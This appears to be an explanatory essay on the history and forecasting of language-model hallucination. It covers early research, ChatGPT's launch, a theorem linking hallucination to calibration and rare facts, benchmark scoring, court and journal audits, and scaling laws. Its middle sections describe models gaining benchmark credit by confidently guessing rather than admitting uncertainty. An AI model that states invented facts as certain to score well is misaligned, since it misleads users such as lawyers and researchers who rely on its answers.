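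In the same year, Anna Rohrbach and colleagues studied programs that write captions for photographs. The programs often mentioned objects that were not in the picture but are usually found in such scenes. The standard scoring methods compared a caption's wording with captions that people had written. Programs with higher scores did not always invent fewer objects, so developers who chose the program with the best score could end up with one that invented more.

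Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google measured the problem in summaries of news articles in 2020. They asked people to compare one-sentence summaries with the original BBC articles, and found that more than 70% of the summaries contained information the articles didn't support. Over 90% of this unsupported information was wrong, rather than true but drawn from outside the article. By then the fault was common and had appeared in programs for several different tasks.

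The problem reappeared in answers to open questions with GPT-3, a far larger language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. The programmer Kevin Lacker asked it who was president of the United States in 1600, and it named Queen Elizabeth I. Other users soon found that GPT-3 would reject many nonsense questions if they first showed it examples of doing so, which made the fault seem to depend on how the question was asked. In 2021 a group at Facebook published *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, so hallucination in chatbots was a recognised research problem more than a year before ChatGPT.

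The last warning was Meta's public demonstration of Galactica, released on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained this language model on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other sources, and offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia articles. Users found that it invented papers, sometimes under the names of real scientists, and that it wrote about made-up subjects, such as the history of bears in space, as readily as real ones, such as the speed of light. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, although its website had warned that language models can hallucinate.

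### Why the findings did not become forecasts

These researchers were describing faults in current systems so that others could fix them. None was trying to forecast anything. When a paper ends with a proposed remedy, readers are more likely to think that the fault will soon be gone.

Researchers' definition of hallucination also made it hard to see how general the problem was. In translation, captioning and summarising, the program works from a source, and a hallucination is output that the source does not support. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually supplies no source. Specialists in translation had no particular reason to consider that a program that misreported a BBC article might be just as unreliable about the world in general.

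Chatbot researchers were focused on problems other than factual accuracy. After 2015, the usual complaint about neural chatbots was that they were dull and answered too many questions with "I don't know". When Google described its chatbot Meena in January 2020, it had people rate whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. The main score did not include whether the reply was true. Rewarding specific replies was a reasonable way to make chatbots less dull, but a specific made-up claim would also have scored well if it made sense in the conversation.

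People who worried that language models would spread falsehoods mostly worried about humans using them to deceive. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, partly because someone might use it to generate misleading news. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026), an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, notes that many of the bold predictions about AI in 2021 concerned misinformation and censorship. Those predictions involved someone who intends to deceive, unlike the case of a student who asks an honest question and gets a false answer from a program that nobody designed to mislead.

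Grace's milestones did not cover how programs fail, so a translation researcher who knew about invented sentences could not report them there. People also pay little attention to a system's faults while nobody depends on it. The false web address that Karpathy's model produced was a curiosity, and the same behaviour became dangerous only when the surrounding text was good enough for a lawyer to file in court.

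### Those who came close

The people who expected language models to become very capable argued mainly from size. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3, Gwern Branwen argued that neural networks gain new abilities as they grow and take in more data. A network can at first get better at predicting text by learning spelling and grammar, but to keep improving it has to learn some facts and some reasoning. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and Gwern admitted that he was among those surprised that the benefits of size continued.

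This was a minority view. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled "much scoffing" at how expensive it was to train such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks, and a consensus that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing. He was right about the direction and importance of progress. His essay was less useful for predicting false statements, because its reasoning implied that larger models would overcome this problem.

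Sceptics of scaling tended to make the opposite mistake. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, written after GPT-3, predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like the product of abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". The first prediction describes hallucination quite well, but AI's results in mathematics show that the second was badly wrong.

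The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the best-known warning in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, so they trust fluent text more than they should. In one of the paper's examples, from 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", with no clue that the translation was wrong, and Israeli police arrested him.

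Bender and her colleagues therefore understood why people would believe a chatbot's inventions. But most of their paper is about other problems, such as the cost of training and the prejudices in text from the web, and they did not say when the public would be consulting such systems. Many people also used their comparison of language models to parrots to argue that the models could never do much. The comparison has proved far better as a warning to readers than as a prediction of what the models could do.

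Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, came closest to describing the chatbot era as a whole. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then wrote 2023 as if that 2022 had happened, and continued year by year. He expected events to "diverge quickly" from the story, and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story written in 2021 that had turned out better.

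In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022, companies train large models to answer questions or to chat. The chatbots are "fun to talk to but erratic", intellectuals consider them shallow, and people pay for them mainly as entertainment. In his forecast for 2023, the excitement is "insane". By 2026, hundreds of millions of people regularly ask chatbots for help, for example with a cover letter, and many treat them as friends. Kokotajlo later told Collier that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can be trained to write it as a chatbot, which can then learn to write notes to itself and search the web. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

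When Kokotajlo's dated predictions were wrong, they were mostly too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that AI matched people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, while he had predicted 2025. He expected the number of chatbot users to level off in 2024, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024. By 2026 ChatGPT alone had passed a billion, well above his figure for all chatbots combined.

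Kokotajlo partly anticipated chatbots' falsehoods. The AI systems in his story make "dumb mistakes", contradict themselves about their own feelings, and offer ideas for safety research that are mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage". That phrase describes the combination of fluency and error better than anything in the surveys. But his story has no invented references, and nobody in it is harmed by believing a chatbot about an ordinary fact. The main threat to truth in the story is propaganda. Governments and campaigns train models to change people's opinions, and the internet splits into rival ideological territories. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he was unsure how large the real effect has been.

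Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, likewise finds that the technical forecasts throughout Kokotajlo's essay held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. One successful story is limited evidence for the method, since people remember it because it succeeded. Still, Kokotajlo published it in advance and in detail, and many separate parts of it came true, which is hard to put down to luck alone. He had doubts of his own, commenting soon after ChatGPT's launch that a month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about having built the story around chatbots.

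### The launch of ChatGPT

By 2022 several companies had chatbots based on large language models. Most kept them private while they worked on the risks, according to the Computer History Museum. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Meta's trouble with Galactica, and called it a "research preview". The company warned in its announcement the same day that the program sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and that this would be hard to fix.

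OpenAI did not foresee the demand for ChatGPT. *The Atlantic* later reported that staff had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users in five days. In March 2023, members of the team told *MIT Technology Review* that they were surprised and did not fully understand why it had spread so fast. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

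The staff were surprised partly because they were used to the technology. The model behind ChatGPT came from a family that had finished training early in 2022, and outside programmers could already use similar models. Jan Leike, who worked on the project, told the magazine that ChatGPT scored about the same as these earlier models on standard benchmarks. Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would therefore have missed the event. The main differences were that ChatGPT was free, anyone could use it, and OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful in conversation.

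Galactica and ChatGPT both invented facts, but only ChatGPT succeeded with the public. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented reference defeats the purpose. OpenAI promised less, and many of ChatGPT's first users wanted a poem, a joke or help with a letter, where accuracy hardly matters.

### How much could anyone have known?

The early signs are easy to pick out now that we know which of them mattered. In 2016, someone reading the research would have found invented facts on a long list of faults, alongside repetition, dullness and abuse, with no obvious reason to single them out. A fair judgement depends on what forecasters could have known at the time, which differs for each of the five ways a forecast can miss.

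Few experts were wrong about whether machines would one day converse. Turing predicted it more than twenty years too early, and the 2022 panel predicted it several years too late. But Kokotajlo's forecast shows that by 2021 a careful person could predict the timing to within a year or two.

In 2016, it was very hard to foresee that a single model would handle many tasks by predicting text. Google's researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until 2017, and before GPT-2 in 2019 there was little evidence that a model trained only to predict text could do this. The Stanford panel pictured separate programs built for particular purposes, which matched everything in use in 2016. By the summer of 2022, forecasters no longer had this excuse, because GPT-3 had been answering questions, writing essays and producing code for two years.

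It was always hard to predict how much people would use chatbots, and even OpenAI's own staff failed to do so when they had the finished product. ELIZA's users had grown attached to a far simpler program, and the Stanford panel remarked that few people had predicted the hours that others would spend "interacting with a display". These were hints that a talking machine would be popular, but not that it would have a million users within a week.

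Of everything they missed about chatbots, forecasters had the least excuse for missing the invented facts, which they could have learned about without a theory of scaling or a guess about public taste. By 2020 researchers had found invented details in machine-generated translations, captions and summaries and had measured how common they were, and by 2021 some were studying the problem in chatbots. Grace's team could have asked in 2022 what a question-answering program would do when it did not know the answer.

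## How a language model comes to invent facts, and whether this will end

In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from a Chinese company, for the birthday of one of their colleagues, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Each reply was a real date in the requested format, so the model had learned how people write birthdays but had not learned Kalai's.

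### Patterns and one-off facts

Spelling, grammar and the usual format of a birthday appear in millions of training documents, and each example helps the model learn from the others. Other examples don't help it learn an isolated fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains the difference by distinguishing systematic facts, which follow from rules as sums do, from arbitrary ones. A model can learn arbitrary facts only through repetition, because no rule would let anyone work out that *The Shining* came out in 1977.

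People who write "was born on" nearly always follow it with a date. A model therefore assigns nearly all of the probability to dates after that phrase, even for an obscure person whose birthday it never learned, and it writes one of them.

A program can easily avoid inventing things by repeating whole documents from its training text, or by answering "I don't know" to everything. But it could not then write a new letter to the bank or explain a poem that nobody had discussed before. Those abilities come from giving some probability to sentences that nobody has written, and some of those sentences are false.

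### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* as a revision of a September 2025 preprint. They show that a model that writes only true statements must also be able to tell true statements from false ones, so a model that has difficulty telling them apart will write some false ones.

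The proof starts with a list of all plausible statements, divided into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. It then sets a test. Half the statements in the test come from the same source as the training text and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each one as valid or not. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem is

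error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures calibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

A model can mislabel a statement in two ways, and both lead it to write false statements. If it labels a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. It can also label valid statements as invalid by giving them probabilities below the threshold. Suppose it does this to 30% of real text. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also comes from below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, because each has a tiny probability and errors far outnumber them, so most of it must be false.

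For example, a person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, and 364 of them are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. Its labelling error rate is 50%, because it mislabels all the valid statements, which are half of those it labels. The theorem then implies that at least 99.7% of the dates it writes will be wrong. Picking a date at random gives about the same error rate, since it would be wrong 364 times in 365.

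### Facts that appear only once

Applying this result to a real model requires knowing how many facts are missing from its training text, and nobody can list them. Alan Turing found a way to use the things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a collector catches 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

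The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of further birthday questions, drawn from the same mix of people, will concern someone whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated base model will answer almost all of those wrongly, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their share of the statements provides an estimate of how often it will be asked about a birthday it never saw.

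The exact theorem subtracts corrections from the 20%. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a billion birthday statements, these total about one percentage point, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19%. With only a million statements, the corrections are much larger and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated program can keep its error rate down to roughly the share of facts seen once, so the estimate is close to exact in this simplified setting. The estimate also fits the fact that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data.

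### What the proof assumes

The birthday theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that questions come from the same mix as the training text. Several of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. For instance, real training text contains mistakes, which a model can repeat. But assuming that facts are unrelated makes the task harder, because a person's first name and nationality give some clue to their age.

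Calibration is the most important assumption. It is useful in a weather forecaster, because a forecast of "30%" tells listeners how much to rely on it. But a base model that gives a date a 30% probability writes that date as plain fact 30% of the time, without showing the reader the probability. The standard training method tends to make base models well calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before the training that made it an assistant and less so afterwards.

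The theorem therefore does not prove that chatbots must hallucinate. The OpenAI preprint gives a counterexample, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. An earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), limits the claim to calibrated models in its title.

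Other theorists have questioned how much the earlier version proves. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of its guarantee becomes empty once the training text is large enough relative to the number of facts left out. The paper also derives new lower bounds on hallucination, so it refines the theory more than it refutes it, and it does not show that developers could escape the problem by collecting more text. According to Kalai and colleagues, an experimental study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely supports the link between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once.

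Invented references are harder to explain with this theory. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several websites and in other papers' reference lists. Few titles should appear only once, yet references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their result gives only a minimum error rate, so a higher rate does not contradict it, but counting rare facts cannot explain all the errors that lawyers and scientists have complained about.

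Some of these other errors disappear as models improve. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, because language models process text in chunks rather than letters. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, works through a problem in writing before it answers. It spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. But working through a problem this way cannot supply a birthday that was never in the training text.

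### A familiar name

Assistants do sometimes decline to answer, and Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic partly traced how in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They followed the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, as it answered questions. They found that, by default, a pattern of activity leads the model to decline. A familiar name sets off other activity that turns this pattern off.

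When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the refusal switched off and the model answered basketball. The refusal stayed on for Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, and the model declined to answer. The researchers then activated the signals for a familiar name, and the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without anyone interfering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the researcher whose small network had invented a web address in 2015, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall his papers. A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it has learned a particular fact about that person. If other models work the same way, they should be especially likely to invent details about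 moderately famous people. This is uncertain because the team studied only one model, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why guessing pays

Training an assistant removes many of a base model's errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a strong incentive to guess remains. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks count only correct answers. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help should get a 3 or 4, and a fair reply that contains hallucinations should get a 5 or 6.

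If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better choice. Brier's rule, by contrast, rewards forecasters for stating their real uncertainty.

The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the benchmark sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. When Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it, the older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it left the rest unanswered. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini came out slightly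 ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, so its lower score had come from leaving questions unanswered.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Some school examinations discourage guessing by taking marks off for errors, and Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

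*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives it as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even. At 60% it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should say that it doesn't know.

The penalty for an error should depend on how much harm the error would do. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. The researchers therefore want the penalty stated in each question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and avoid guessing when an error could do serious harm.

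They tried this in February 2026 with four leading models, and all four declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them all.

### Would better grading be enough?

Changing the benchmarks would not remove every reward for guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate replies during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, even ones with errors. Customers may share these preferences. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would spoil the experience of using a chatbot.

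Developers, however, can get models to decline more questions before benchmarks reward it. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when nearly every major benchmark still gave no credit for doing so. In experiments mostly on mathematics and other questions with checkable answers, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

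The argument about benchmarks explains the incentive well, but nobody has shown how much of the remaining hallucination that incentive causes. Measuring that would require comparing similar models whose developers had used different grading. The February 2026 test instead compared ways of scoring and prompting finished models.

### How often models hallucinate

The table gives the results of that test on SimpleQA, with no web search and no stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by a percentage point. For the last two columns, the model answered each question twice, compared the answers and declined to answer if they disagreed.

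| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right after self-check | Wrong after self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar error rates for different reasons. Gemini answered far more questions correctly but almost never declined to answer, while Claude declined a third of the questions. When the researchers told Claude always to guess, its share of right answers rose from 37% to 46%. The self-check cut errors for every model, by two-thirds or more for three of them, but it also lowered the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

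These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. OpenAI built SimpleQA largely from questions that one of its earlier models had got wrong, and a typical one asks for the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president. Most people's questions are easier, and many chatbots can look things up. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 4.8% of the model's answers in reasoning mode contained a factual error, compared with 22% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The questions were typical of ChatGPT's users, and web search was switched on.

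Search helps most with the facts that training handles worst, because a search engine can find a birthday that appears only once on the web. But search also introduces new errors. Haus Research checked 1,826 citations that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave for claims about 210 technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page would not open or contained none of the figures cited, according to *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) on The AI Downside, a blog that exists to document AI's failings. A broken link does not prove that a claim is false, but a citation that does not support its claim is of little use for checking it.

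A second audit described by The AI Downside found a network of 215,128 machine-made pages recommending software, apparently written for AI search tools to find. The network had become the third-largest source for Perplexity's product recommendations. A chatbot that repeats such a page accurately has not hallucinated, but its user still gets bad information.

Published rates also differ because researchers count different things. Some count the share of answers that contain any error, so a long answer is more likely to fail than a short one. Others count individual claims or citations. Rates also depend on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when the questions were about settled science. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21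 sources, did not combine their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

Even on the same test, the same model can get different results. OpenAI elsewhere puts the small GPT-5 model's error rate on SimpleQA at 26%, compared with 20.8% in the run by Kalai and colleagues. A claim that a model "hallucinates 5% of the time" therefore means little unless we know which questions were asked, how errors were counted, what share of questions the model declined and whether it could search.

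### Evidence from courts and journals

Courts provide some evidence of how often invented facts get past chatbot users, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases that a filing cites. Laboratory tests cannot show this. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

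The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though he may find more. Meanwhile, lawyers were using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Since cases fell while use grew, the chance of a fake citation reaching a court seems to have fallen considerably.

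Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Lawyers may also have learned to check, after three years of well-publicised penalties, and judges may no longer think every fake citation worth mentioning in a decision. The database can't be used to separate these causes. Charlotin started it to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem, and has concluded that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

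Experienced lawyers still cite cases invented by AI. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, so she may not have set out to use a chatbot. A week earlier, a British tracker run by the barrister Matthew Lee had reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

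Science has a larger problem, because few people look up every reference in a paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Non-existent references rose sharply once researchers began to use language models widely, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Journals and the websites that host early drafts caught only a fraction of them. Many of these papers predate the best current models, so the audit shows the harm already done better than it shows how often today's models invent references.

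### Forecasts that the problem would end

Soon after the launch of ChatGPT, several prominent people predicted when hallucination would end. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, wrote on Twitter that language models' hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He was wrong. In February 2026 the best of four leading models still answered more than a quarter of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly, and courts were seeing more invented cases than in any later quarter of that year. Suleyman's *Agents of action* later predicted that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate". This came true, but the prediction was so vague that it would have been hard to get wrong.

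Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more careful forecast in Delhi the same month. He said the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", or between December 2024 and June 2025, as O'Brien (2023) reports in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*. In April 2025 OpenAI released o4-mini, which got three-quarters of SimpleQA's questions wrong, though it was a small model facing deliberately hard questions. GPT-5's much lower rates came in August, two months after Altman's deadline. If GPT-5 counts as "much, much better", he was right about the direction and only slightly early on the date.

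Altman added that by then "we won't still talk about these", but three months after his deadline, his company published a paper on why language models hallucinate.

Others made the same mistake with shorter deadlines. In April 2024, a former Google researcher predicted that hallucinations would be solvable within a year (Fortune, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, 2024). A problem can be solvable for years without anyone solving it, which makes the forecast hard to disprove, but in the plain sense of "solvable" it failed.

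These optimists may have treated hallucination as a lack of ability, which it partly is. Models had been gaining abilities quickly, so it was reasonable to expect this gap to close. But much of the remaining problem depends on whether a model answers or declines when it is unsure, and greater ability does not determine which it does. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more SimpleQA questions correctly than GPT-5-mini did, but it also gave more wrong answers.

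### The forecast that it could not be fixed

Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, took the opposite view. "This isn't fixable," she told O'Brien in 2023, saying the problem was inherent in the mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. More than three years later nobody has fixed it completely, so her forecast has done better than Suleyman's. But it can never be proved right, because it has no end date.

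Her reasons have held up less well. Bender said that language models only ever make things up, and that when their text is correct, "that is by chance". A program that picked names and dates by chance would get almost none of SimpleQA's questions right, but Gemini 3 Pro got 71%. The model had clearly learned many facts in training, even though nobody designed it as a database.

Bender's most useful prediction, which has attracted less attention, was that even if developers made models right more often, the remaining errors would be more obscure and so harder for readers to notice. The theory of rare facts gives a reason to expect this, because models are most likely to get facts wrong when few people have written about them. There are also early signs of it in the courts. The legal news site Law.com reported in November 2026 that fake citations were falling and that subtler errors might be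 taking their place. Those errors take longer to catch, because a judge's clerk can discover in a minute that a case does not exist but has to read a real case to find that a brief misstates it.

The economist Daron Acemoglu was also sceptical. In January 2024 he predicted that AI would disappoint everyone that year, and Fortune (2024) noted alongside his forecast that researchers had yet to solve hallucination. They did not solve it in 2024, but ChatGPT kept gaining users rapidly. Anyone who assumed that people would not use an unreliable chatbot would have badly underestimated how widely ChatGPT would spread.

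The most accurate forecast in O'Brien's article came from Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, a company that sold AI writing tools to marketing firms. He did not know whether models would ever stop inventing facts entirely, but thought they would "probably just continue to get better and better over time". He gave no date or rate, so his forecast would have been of little use to a court or a school.

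Hallucination will probably continue to decline without disappearing. Nothing in the theory rules out a chatbot in 2036 that almost never invents a fact, provided that it looks up what it has not learned and declines to answer when the search fails. Whether companies sell such a chatbot depends on how many refusals their customers will accept. A forecast can be scored only if it specifies the test, whether the model may search, and how many wrong answers and refusals are allowed. None of the forecasts made in 2023 specified all of these.

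## Why training trends do not say what a model will be able to do

The people who predicted in 2023 that hallucination would end relied on judgement. Developers of language models can also use formulas to predict, from small training runs, how well a much larger model will predict text. These formulas have a much better record than surveys of researchers. But users want a chatbot to do tasks for them, and a forecast of how well it will predict text doesn't show which tasks it will be able to do.

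### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error in predicting text to the model's size, data and computing power. Researchers call this error "loss". The loss on each piece of text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that piece before seeing it. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. A model's overall loss is the average over a very large amount of text.

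Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the best-known law to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in its training. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. *A* and *B* set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

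The team's estimates were 1.69 for *E*, 406.4 for *A*, 410.7 for *B*, 0.34 for *a* and 0.28 for *b*. With these values, doubling a model's size cuts the size penalty by about 21%. Halving that penalty takes nearly eight times as many weights, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text.

Developers use the law mainly to decide how to use a limited amount of computing, since the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. The AI company DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion pieces of text. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.993, for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.936.

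As the law predicted, Chinchilla, the smaller model, was better. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it got 67.5% right, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. But the law could not have been used to predict that a difference of 0.06 in loss would correspond to a difference of seven points on an exam.

Predictions of loss can be wrong too. A scaling law from 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built models that were too large for their data. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They think the results differed partly because the older study had used much smaller models.

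Even their own methods disagree for very large models. Two of the methods give fairly similar recommended amounts of training text for a model with 400 million weights, at 7.7 billion and 9.2 billion pieces, but for a model with a trillion weights the amounts are 26.5 trillion and 94.1 trillion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise finds that the formula predicts loss less well as the gap in computing power between the small models and the large one grows.

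The law also contains no dates, so a forecaster who wants to predict the loss of the best model in ten years must first guess how large that model will be and how much text its developers will have.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of this kind of forecast on a major commercial model. The company fitted a simpler law, in which loss depends only on computing power, to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to predict very accurately the model's final loss on the company's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training text.

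OpenAI also tried to predict an ability: how well GPT-4 would write short Python functions, as measured by the HumanEval benchmark. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its forecasts before training ended, basing them on models with at least 1,000 times less computing power. The forecasts were accurate for the group that OpenAI shows in detail and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

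This method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, so it can't predict an ability that they lack altogether. OpenAI fitted its formula to problems that every model could solve at least once in many attempts, because it couldn't reliably estimate success rates very close to zero.

Another task showed that a clear trend can reverse. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

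GPT-4 also scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI published no forecast of that jump, though a law school would have found one far more useful than a forecast of loss on computer code.

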